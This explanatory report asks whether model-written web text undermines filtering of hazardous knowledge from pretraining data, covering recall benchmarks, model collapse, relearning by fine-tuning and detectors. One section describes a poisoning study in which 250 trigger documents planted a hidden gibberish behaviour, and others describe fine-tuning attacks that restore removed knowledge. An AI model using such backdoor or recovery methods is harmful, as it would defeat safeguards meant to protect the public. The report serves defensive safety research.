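*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a single-author study from the company Pine AI, is the widest test. Li wrote or collected 1,400 short questions, such as the founding year of a little-known institution, and sorted them into seven tiers according to the smallest of six models that could answer each one. On the hardest tier, the typical model answered about 8% correctly and the best ones 22% to 28%, partly by lucky guessing. These scores are lower than they otherwise would be because the hardest tier consists of questions that the strongest of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong.

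Larger models recalled more facts. Among 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score across all tiers. Release date made almost no difference once Li accounted for size. A newer model of the same size may reason better, but it can't deduce the year a village school opened. It has to store the year, and each parameter can hold only a few bits of information. On the second-hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and GPT-5 scored 43.9%. As developers train larger source models, the text they generate should be able to include more rare detail.

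*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model stores from what it can recall. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as recalled only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which reversed the relationship. Gemini-3-Pro found rare facts harder to recall than common ones.

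| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled directly | Stored facts recalled after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least-read fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

"Thinking" here means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Multiplying across the bottom row shows that the model could recall about 60% of all the rare facts directly, and about 79% after thinking.

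These scores are far higher than Li's because even the least-read Wikipedia articles come from a site that corpus builders favour. An unusual laboratory measurement may appear in only one paper. But the requirement to answer reversed questions is strict, since someone who asks a chatbot to explain a subject needs the fact in only one direction.

O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence closer to weapons-related biology. They ran their proxy benchmark on six open-weight models from other developers, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the models couldn't compare the answer options, they scored between 36% and 50%, against 25% for random guessing. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew roughly 15% to 33% of the answers. So small models could write down a minority of this material from memory, and Li's results suggest that much larger ones could write down more.

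All of these tests score short answers. Published error rates for long technical explanations are much harder to find, and the short-answer figures don't convert easily into them. Suppose a page contains 20 technical details and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The whole page is correct only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), but on average 18 of the 20 details are correct. A person who relied on the whole page could be badly misled by the other two, while a model in training can still learn the 18 correct ones.

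### How rare facts vanish when models train on models

The best-known reason to expect model-written text to lose rare detail is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models deteriorate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes how these models first lose the rarest parts of the distribution and can end up writing nearly the same thing every time.

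They identified three sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent its data, the training procedure may fit the data imperfectly, and the next model is trained on only a finite sample of what the last one could have written. The third is enough to cause collapse on its own. If a model writes M passages and mentions a fact in a share q of them, the expected number of mentions is q × M. When q is smaller than 1/M, that number is below one, so the fact will often be missing. If it is, a later model trained only on those passages cannot learn it.

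Model-written text can lose a rare detail in a single generation. Suppose three passages in a corpus of a million give the year a village brewery opened. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes a million new passages, which become the next model's entire corpus. The new corpus mentions the year three times on average, but there is a 5% chance (e⁻³) that it never does. Each later generation starts from however many mentions survived.

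For a single starting mention, the chance that the fact has gone by generation n is

eₙ = exp(eₙ₋₁ − 1), with e₀ = 0.

For k starting mentions, the chance is eₙ multiplied by itself k times.

| Mentions in the original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 30 | Almost never | Almost never | 0.6% |

The average number of mentions stays the same throughout. Since the fact disappears in many cases, it must become more common in the others. Chance can therefore spread a rare fact as well as remove it.

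Real models mention rare facts less often than their training data does. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common methods of generating text favour likely word sequences, so even a model that had learned its data perfectly would write common things too often. If the brewery model mentioned the year only half as often as its training data did, the fact with three mentions would be gone after five generations 94% of the time, instead of 39%.

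Shumailov and colleagues also tested collapse on a language model. They further trained OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text, then used it to generate a replacement collection of the same size. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated this for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Training on generated text worsened this by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation, performance fell only slightly.

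This experiment probably exaggerates how much rare detail is lost in ordinary chatbot use. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which *ForTIFAI* criticises for favouring common text, and their model was thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot.

### What happens when human text stays in the corpus

Developers seldom train on model-written text alone, because old web pages don't vanish when new ones appear. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of language to show that collapse is unavoidable with only generated text, but can be avoided with a mixture of real and generated text if the generated share stays below a maximum that depends on the setting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several later studies reduced collapse by keeping the real data and adding generated data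 to it.

In the brewery example, the three original passages would then remain in every corpus, so the fact could not disappear, but it could become harder to learn. If the corpus grew from one million passages to six million over five rounds and none of the new passages mentioned the brewery, the fact's share of the text would fall to a sixth of what it was. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) credits this approach with preventing complete collapse, but rare material could still be partly lost.

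Collapse can also be slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated its speed for simple distributions and found that forgetting takes a long time when each generation produces many samples. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. It also cites a complaint that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several different failures. For hazardous knowledge, the relevant failure is the loss of particular facts, and a model can stop improving on average without losing them.

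Developers who don't filter keep the human-written papers in their corpora, so their models can continue to learn the hazardous material and write about it, and model collapse is unlikely to end that supply. In a filtered corpus, most human-written documents on the subject are gone, and model-written pages could supply much of what remains. Those pages can be only one generation removed from human text, however, and the steepest losses in the table take several generations.

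*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on generated text did not necessarily make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, even though the generated text contained a narrower range of word sequences. Textbook-style generated text was an exception and showed patterns like those of model collapse. This is relevant because chatbot explanations of technical subjects often resemble textbooks.

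An average can also hide uneven effects. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on accumulated generated data for school maths tended to get better at skills it already had and worse at its weak ones. If facts behave like skills, which is only an analogy, training on generated text would strengthen a model's knowledge of well-known biology and weaken its knowledge of the obscure parts.

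### What if the model has the source in front of it?

A chatbot asked to explain a pasted paper avoids most of the recall problem, because it only has to find the detail in its prompt. Even the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered specialised questions well when given the relevant abstract. A chatbot that searches the web can do the same with the pages it finds.

Rewriting can also preserve enough for another model to learn from. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on reworded exam questions, its score on the original exam rose by 31 points. But those rewordings were meant to keep the whole question. A short summary leaves out some numbers and conditions, and the omitted details may be the ones that made the source hazardous. No study covered here counts how many specific findings from a technical paper remain in the summaries that people post.

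The larger concern is repetition. Suppose that two web pages carry an obscure paper and 200 people publish chatbot summaries of it. If one summary in ten keeps a particular measurement, the number of pages containing it rises from 2 to 22. If the hazard filter misses 2% of the originals and 5% of the summaries, about one of those pages would get through on average, compared with 0.04 if only the originals existed. These numbers are invented, and most obscure papers attract few readers, let alone 200 who publish summaries. But even if most summaries drop a fact, they can still increase its presence in a corpus if there are enough of them. This calculation doesn't cover how many copies a model needs before it learns the fact.

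A single site could repeat rare technical detail by using a model to write an article for every paper in a scientific database. It would cover far more obscure papers than readers would, because it would not select papers by popularity, and the model could work from each paper's text. This seems a more plausible route for rare detail than ordinary chatbot answers from memory. However, such a site would usually produce only one article per paper, so the number of mentions would not grow much unless other people copied or rewrote that article.

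### Can a model write down something its training data lacked?

A model with no outside source can only use information that reached it through its training data. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If F is an unknown fact, D is the training data and Y is the text that the model writes from it, then

I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Writing more text doesn't raise the limit. A model can guess a founding year correctly by luck, but someone who doesn't already know the year can't tell the lucky guess from the wrong ones.

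Li ran into this limit when he had GPT-5 write questions of specified difficulty. About 82% of them fell into the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty he asked for, and to get harder questions he had to draw on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and on academic publication records. Thinking didn't help much either. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of facts that the models had not stored. Some of those may have been good inferences from related facts.

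The inequality allows a model to do two things that matter for hazardous knowledge. It can combine facts from different documents to state a conclusion that they together imply but no single one contains. It can also put material that only a specialist would understand into plain language. Neither adds information in the mathematical sense, but both may make a big difference to a reader, or to a smaller model trained on the result.

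### Does wrong technical text drown out the right kind?

Models that lack a fact often invent one. Li describes asking successive models about a yearly computer-security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from a single year. If models fill the web with invented details about hazardous subjects, the errors might keep a model trained on that text from learning the correct details.

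Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of new web pages written with models and the monthly rate of factual errors (a correlation of −0.19, with a p-value of 0.27). To measure errors, they used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against those claims.

That result is weak evidence about rare technical detail. With about 33 monthly samples, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.34 would have counted as significant. The researchers compared months with one another and did not directly compare model-written pages with human ones. They counted a claim as an error only if reliable evidence contradicted it, so a false figure about an obscure laboratory method would probably have been classed as having too little evidence.

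*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites work on model collapse in which models kept writing fluent, confident prose after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. In the paper's own small retraining test, however, contaminated text caused no loss of accuracy.

Errors are more likely to displace a fact when they agree with each other. As a rough approximation, a model trained on conflicting statements in the same context gives each one a probability equal to its share of the mentions. Suppose four pages give the correct year for the brewery and six give wrong years. If the six wrong years all differ, the correct year gets 40% and each wrong year gets 10%, so the model's most likely answer is still correct. If all six pages give the same wrong year, that year gets 60% and becomes the most likely answer.

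Li's data suggest that different models tend to make different mistakes. He found that on questions about rare facts, each version of GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer as the next version less than 10% of the time. But many people could still publish the same mistake if they asked one popular chatbot the same question, and several models could repeat an error from one influential page.

As an extra safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues tried a deliberate form of dilution using false biology papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the papers in two versions. The changes in the weaker version were meant to look plausible to a non-expert. The stronger version kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the specialised content with muddled school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the data for the last stage of pretraining.

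Training on false text gave no convincing protection beyond filtering alone. When the researchers later retrained the models on genuine papers, those trained on the false versions seemed to learn slightly more slowly, but only on the multiple-choice test. Their scores on the other tests rose more often than they fell. The researchers had expected better results because a smaller experiment at Anthropic had taught a model false beliefs. They suspect that rewriting each document separately produced inconsistent errors instead of a consistent false account.

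Ordinary chatbot mistakes are also haphazard, and they are milder than the ones in this experiment, usually leaving much of the surrounding text correct. A developer would therefore have little reason to rely on chatbot mistakes as a safeguard, though the experiment used small models and a proxy benchmark that can't distinguish real knowledge from better guessing.

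## How much hazardous text must get through before a filtered model learns it?

In published experiments, filtered models needed from about 100,000 to more than 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject to catch up with an unfiltered model. The range is wide partly because the researchers defined catching up differently. Nearly all the figures come from deliberately retraining a finished model, whereas text that slips past a filter reaches the model during pretraining, mixed into a huge amount of other text.

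### Retraining a filtered model on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of text. They used 24,453 documents of the kind their filter removes and went through the set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters). They report that the filtered models resisted this attack, while safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either.

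The team does not consider 10,000 steps many, because anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP benchmark and its document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous documents would probably take more expertise to assemble.

Two other studies found that filtered models recovered sooner. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia with the biology articles removed. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they could predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens of biology text, or 92 million if the filter had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Biology made up 3.7% of the original 3.7 billion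 tokens, or about 137 million, so relearning it took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the filter had removed.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a much lower figure for medicine. They ranked a corpus of educational web pages by medical content and removed the top 20% of its tokens before training models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, to predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

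| Study | Model size | Measure of recovery | Tokens after filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answers to proxy questions | Resisted 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Prediction of Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Prediction of PubMed papers | 0.1 million |

A model can probably learn the vocabulary, layout and phrasing of medical papers from a few dozen of them, and predicting the next word depends partly on these. Answering a specialist's question requires the particular fact, so the benchmark is a more relevant test for hazardous knowledge. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a better attack might have succeeded where theirs failed. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning settings that reached their target with the fewest tokens.

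DETER is Glarou and Jaggi's method for making a filtered model harder to retrain. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the model assign their text a lower probability. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, more than 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as many.

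Overall ability barely changed, although the models became worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. The method trains against documents that the filter caught, so it can counteract the ones the filter missed only if its effect spreads to them. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their filter to test whether it does.

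### Why scattered pages may teach less

Pages that leak through a filter may be far apart in the training data. Chang, Park and colleagues studied the effect of such gaps in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose intermediate versions and training data were public, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In some runs, the model trained on the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. In others, it trained on a new paraphrase each time, or on the passage only once.

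After each exposure, the model gave the invented fact a higher probability. The gain then faded as the model trained on other text. The researchers found that the share of the gain that survived fell with the logarithm of the time since the last exposure:

change in share retained ≈ −k × log(t₂ / t₁),

where t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps since that exposure. In the 7-billion-parameter model, k was between 0.14 and 0.26, and a larger k means faster forgetting. A new exposure adds to whatever remains of the earlier ones.

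If the gap between exposures is long enough for the whole gain from each one to disappear, the exposures never add up. Chang and colleagues call this gap the learnability threshold, and caution that their estimates come from a controlled experiment and may not match the real threshold. Suppose a model trains for 250,000 steps and a fact leaks through 20 times. The exposures would come about 12,500 steps apart, which is 125 times as far apart as in the experiment and much farther apart than exposures to a famous fact.

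Fine-tuning leaves much less time for forgetting than pretraining does, because nearly every step covers the same subject and the test follows soon after. It also tends to use small batches, the sets of passages a model processes before each update. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 passages. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 passages to 128, the model learned more from each exposure but also forgot faster, and the estimated time until it lost the whole gain was dozens of times shorter. Fine-tuning results therefore probably overstate how many rare facts a model would keep from the same number of tokens scattered through pretraining.

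Scattering may do more to keep a model from learning rare facts than from learning a whole field that the filter covers badly. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a subject can work less well than pretraining on the same text. A model that sees a subject thousands of times during pretraining could build up background knowledge that makes new details easier to learn.

### When a filter misses a known share

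Shilov and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they knew exactly how much target text remained during pretraining. They trained 64-million-parameter models on simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories unlabelled so that a filter would miss them. Filtering became much less effective at keeping the models ignorant of Spanish when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through. Claude 3 Haiku had translated the stories into Spanish, so the leaked text was model-written.

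However, a language is unusually easy to learn from a small leak. Every Spanish story repeats the same common words and grammar, so each one helps a model understand the others. The pages that teach a particular laboratory fact may have almost nothing else in common, so a small leak should do less harm there. In the Wikipedia experiment, which is closer to the hazardous case, models knew less biology when the filter also removed neighbouring subjects than when it removed only biology articles. Text on other subjects can evidently teach a model some of the removed subject.

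Selective gradient masking is meant to contain leaks. It reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and lets documents labelled as that subject update only that part. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled documents on the subject tend to update the same part, apparently because the model already handles the subject there.

When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, went unlabelled, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The method therefore blocked more than 99% of the leak. Among models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. These models are far too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, and the target text was a larger share of the corpus than hazardous text would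 be on the web.

The Deep Ignorance models trained by O'Brien and colleagues provide incidental evidence at a larger scale. The filter's 2% miss rate implies that it left about 80,000 pages on the target subject. If those pages were of average length for the corpus, the filtered models were trained on roughly 100 million tokens of proxy text. They still did little or no better than chance when they couldn't see the answer options. The count of missed pages is an estimate, and those pages were probably less detailed than the ones the filter caught. But the result suggests that a model of that size can train on a lot of leaked text without learning much that the benchmark measures.

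### How many mentions does one fact need?

The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact is not fixed, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures learning as a curve of how often a model recalls a fact against how many times it has encountered it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this link appears early in pretraining. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites earlier experiments in which removing the documents related to a question made models worse at answering it.

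Estimates of how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact tend to be high. Yang and Band (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, write that models must train on hundreds to thousands of different versions of it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues controlled the number of mentions by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and adding paraphrased documents about them to pretraining data. In their main experiments, each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions not seen in training.

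In separate tests in one language, models with no exposure to the facts scored about the same as guessing. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each early exposure therefore helps more than a later one.

The same experiments measured how much a mention in one language helps a model answer questions in another. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, a mention in the other language helped 0.9% as much as a mention in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. If a filter misses hazardous text in some languages, that text might add little to what the model can say in English. But someone could still ask in the language of the leaked text, and the increase with model size suggests that larger models may transfer more knowledge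 between languages.

How a model learns a repeated passage also depends on whether the wording varies. Chang and colleagues found that identical copies of a passage produced a bigger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the model forgot the copies faster, and by the end of the experiment the two were about level. Removing duplicates from the training data would eliminate the copies but leave most of the paraphrases, so the summaries that different people get from chatbots could be a fairly efficient way of teaching a model a fact.

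Far fewer versions can be enough in fine-tuning. In a *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) experiment on facts about companies, accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases and began to level off at about three. But the researchers trained an existing model on a small, focused collection, with little other text to dilute the facts.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model needs to see 100 differently worded mentions of a fact to learn it, and the hazard filter misses 2% of mentions. The crawl would have to contain 5,000 mentions, or 2,000 if the filter missed 5%. Rare knowledge doesn't appear that often, so it should be the hardest for a filtered model to learn. Facts repeated on many pages would leak most easily, but they are also the easiest for a person to look up.

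These counts come mostly from small models and invented facts. A real fact may need fewer mentions because it connects to things the model already knows. Chang and colleagues also found that each exposure taught a 7-billion-parameter model more than it taught a 1-billion-parameter one, so the largest current models could need far fewer mentions.

### What 250 documents can and cannot teach

A much smaller number, 250 documents, often comes up in discussions of training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. After training, the models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. The attack did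 not work with 100 documents.

The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues concluded that its success depends on the number of such documents rather than their share of the corpus.

All 250 documents taught the model the same association, between one phrase and gibberish, and ordinary text is unlikely to have contained the phrase and taught the model something else about it. Producing gibberish requires no knowledge, but a technical capability consists of many facts and the relations between them, so a few hundred pages would have less text about each. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 hazardous pages could teach a model to do hazardous work.

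Suppose the capability involves 1,000 facts, each fact needs 100 mentions, and a typical page mentions 20 of them. The model would need 5,000 pages, and 250 would supply only 5% of the mentions. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the number of pages needed grows with the amount to be learned. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours, including switching from English to German, and left open whether more complex ones need more data. They also found that further training on clean text weakened the language-switching behaviour.

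Their result undermines the argument that a fixed amount of leaked text becomes harmless once the corpus is big enough. They trained some models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of clean text, and the attack worked about as well. This seems to conflict with the learnability threshold, under which longer gaps between exposures should prevent learning. One possible explanation is that little else in the corpus competes with a unique trigger, whereas new text keeps changing what a model has learned about an ordinary subject. Larger models also learn more from each exposure, which may offset the dilution. Until someone runs a similar experiment with technical facts, developers can't safely assume that a small percentage of hazardous text will have little effect.

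### Do model-written pages add much to ordinary filter misses?

A hazard filter lets some human-written pages through as well. Whether model-written text matters therefore depends partly on how many hazardous pages it adds to those. For each group, multiply its share of the crawl by the density of hazardous pages in it, the share that the quality classifier keeps, and the share that the hazard filter misses. Dividing the result for model-written pages by the result for human-written pages gives the ratio

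R = [a / (1 − a)] × (relative density) × (relative keep rate) × (relative miss rate),

where a is the model-written share of the crawl, and each relative value is the model-written figure divided by the human-written one. If R is 1, the two groups supply equal numbers of leaked hazardous pages.

Take a as 0.24, from the measured share for August 2026. Assume that hazardous text is a tenth as common in model-written pages, that the quality classifier keeps model-written pages 1.3 times as often, and that the hazard filter misses them twice as often. Then

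R = (0.24 / 0.76) × 0.1 × 1.3 × 2 ≈ 0.08.

Model-written pages would add about 8% to the leak from human-written pages. With the other values fixed, R would reach 1 at a relative density of about 1.2, meaning hazardous text would be slightly more common in model-written pages than in human-written ones.

Only the value of a comes from a measurement, and it counts pages, not tokens. The other three values are assumptions. The assumed density is low because model-written text has grown mostly on small, non-technical sites. But a density of 0.1 implies that models wrote only about 3% of the hazardous pages in the crawl, compared with 6% of pages on university sites and 33% of English pages in general. R would be about 0.17 if models wrote 6% of hazardous pages, and about 1.3 if they wrote 33%.

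| Assumptions | a | Relative density | Relative keep rate | Relative miss rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.24 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Corpus drawn equally from all snapshots since 2019 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Quality classifier keeps model-written pages half as often | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Models wrote 6% of hazardous pages | 0.24 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.17 |
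| Better filter, but only for human-written text | 0.24 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Models wrote 33% of hazardous pages | 0.24 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.3 |

In the fifth row, the developer cuts the miss rate for human-written pages to a quarter of its old value and leaves the rate for model-written pages unchanged. R rises fourfold even though the total leak falls. A filter that works well on everything except model-written text can therefore have a higher R than one that works badly on both human-written and model-written text.

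Knowing R also isn't enough to tell whether the total would teach a model anything. For every 80,000 human-written pages that a filter missed, an R of 0.08 would add about 6,600 model-written ones, or 8 million tokens at the average page length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed far less than that to catch up on medical text. But O'Brien and colleagues' models had probably already been trained on about 12 times as much leaked text without learning to answer the proxy questions. An extra 8% would probably change little for a model of that size. The effect on a much larger model is unknown.

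Because R is an average over all hazardous pages, it can be low overall but high for particular facts. In the earlier example of an obscure paper that 200 people summarised with a chatbot, the filter let through, on average, about one summary containing a particular measurement and 0.04 originals. R for that measurement would be about 25, so models would have written nearly all the leaked text containing it. But one leaked page would probably be far too few to teach the measurement to a model of the sizes tested so far.

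## Can detectors of model-written text close the gap?

Detectors can close only part of the gap. A good detector could find most of the model-written pages in a crawl, but detectors make more mistakes on ordinary web pages than on test passages, and whether a model wrote a page is weak evidence of whether it contains hazardous knowledge. Detectors look more useful for directing a hazard filter to pages it may have missed than for deleting all model-written text. Leaving out every snapshot taken since late 2022 would work better, but a model trained on the rest would lack recent knowledge.

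### How do detectors work?

A developer builds a trained classifier by collecting texts by people and texts by language models, then training a neural network to give the second group higher scores. The detector flags every text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Open Pangram, which Visokay and colleagues ran on all their pages, is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that Pangram Labs retrained for this purpose. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the company's commercial detector is also a trained classifier. Pangram looks for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrains it on them to push the false-positive rate towards zero.

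Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It relies on the fact that models tend to choose words that other models consider likely. One language model gives each word in the text a probability p₁, and a high value of −log p₁ means that the word was hard to predict. Unusual subjects make any text harder to predict, whoever wrote it, so Binoculars divides by the value it would expect for a model's choice of words:

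score = average of −log p₁ for the actual words / average of −log p₁ for the words that a second model predicts.

Suppose the bottom number is 3.0 for a passage about medieval drains. A person's version might average 3.3 on top and a model's version 2.4, giving scores of 1.1 and 0.8. Binoculars flags text with low scores. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how predictable the words are, and how much that predictability varies through the text.

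A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a model's operator adds while the model is writing. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Someone with the key can count the favoured words. In a text of T words without a watermark, about T/2 should be favoured, so a count of g gives

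z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 130 of a text's 200 words are ones the watermark favours, the z-score is about 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. Watermark detection can therefore have very few false positives, but a corpus builder would need a key or a checking tool from every company that uses watermarks. Anyone running an open-weight model can choose not to watermark its output, and some of these models refuse very few hazardous requests. A page without a watermark could have been written by a person or a model.

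### Scoring a whole corpus

SynthSentry, the tool that Myakala and colleagues described in September 2026, scores a collection of documents instead of judging each one. It calculates three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rarer down a frequency list, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Model-written text should have fewer rare sequences and produce less disagreement. SynthSentry then compares the averages with those of a reference sample from before chatbots, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

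s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

Here f holds the three statistics for the new collection, μ holds their averages in the reference sample, and Σ describes how they vary together. If the statistics were uncorrelated and lay 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, s would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. To choose a threshold, the software repeatedly draws samples of clean text and finds the score that only 5% of them exceed.

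The evidence for SynthSentry is thin. Its main test used 36 collections of 20 short documents, mixing hand-written sentences with repetitive templates. The combined score ranked the collections by their share of templates with a correlation of 0.93, but a score based on vocabulary alone reached 0.97. Fluent chatbot text keeps a varied vocabulary, so it would be a harder test. The researchers had not yet compared SynthSentry with simply averaging an ordinary detector's scores.

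The method for choosing the threshold looks more useful. When the team used a simpler method, the tool wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, medical and encyclopedic samples instead of the intended 5%. With repeated sampling, it flagged between 4% and 7% of each type of clean text. Most of those samples came from templates too.

Deleting the highest-scoring parts of a corpus can also remove useful facts. In a small experiment with eight invented facts, deleting three-quarters of the parts removed two facts in one run and three in another. SynthSentry might help a developer compare the share of model-written text in two sources, but a few hazardous pages would barely change either source's score.

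### How often are detectors wrong?

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages by four models. They calculated the chance that a detector would score a random model-written passage above a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Pangram, the chance was at least 0.998 for every combination of model and type of writing. For an open classifier trained on GPT-2 output, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.78.

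The large gap between those two detectors means a free tool trained on old models is a poor substitute for a current one. However, the passages were novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and none were scientific or technical writing.

Epoch AI did include scientific writing. It collected 495 human passages by 99 authors. For each author, it had three recent models write a new passage in the author's style, then another on the same topic from a short, plain prompt.

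| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain prompt, missed | Imitated style, missed | Imitated scientific style, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% | 29% |

A chatbot summary that someone requests in one line and pastes into a blog is closest to the plain-prompt passages, which the detectors caught almost every time. A scientist who has a model draft text in the scientist's own style would get something more like the passages in the last column. Each figure in that column is based on only 99 passages, and Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss.

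A detector that flags none of 495 human-written passages could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 7 million human-written pages in an average snapshot of 1.59 billion.

Detectors have done worse on real web pages than on benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, the detector flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused some of them.

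Pangram 4, the commercial detector, caught 71% of the non-English model-written benchmark texts, compared with 36% for Open Pangram. The overlap between the two detectors implies that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of the English texts, compared with 72% for Open Pangram. Pangram 4 almost never mistook old web pages for model-written text. But Pangram charges by the word, and the researchers could not afford to run it on their whole sample. Many of the benchmark texts came from 2023 models, so both detectors may perform differently on text from newer models.

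Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false positives. Only 0.3% of 1.77 million old English pages triggered both Open Pangram and Binoculars. But Binoculars missed most of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the combination would find little of the model-written text.

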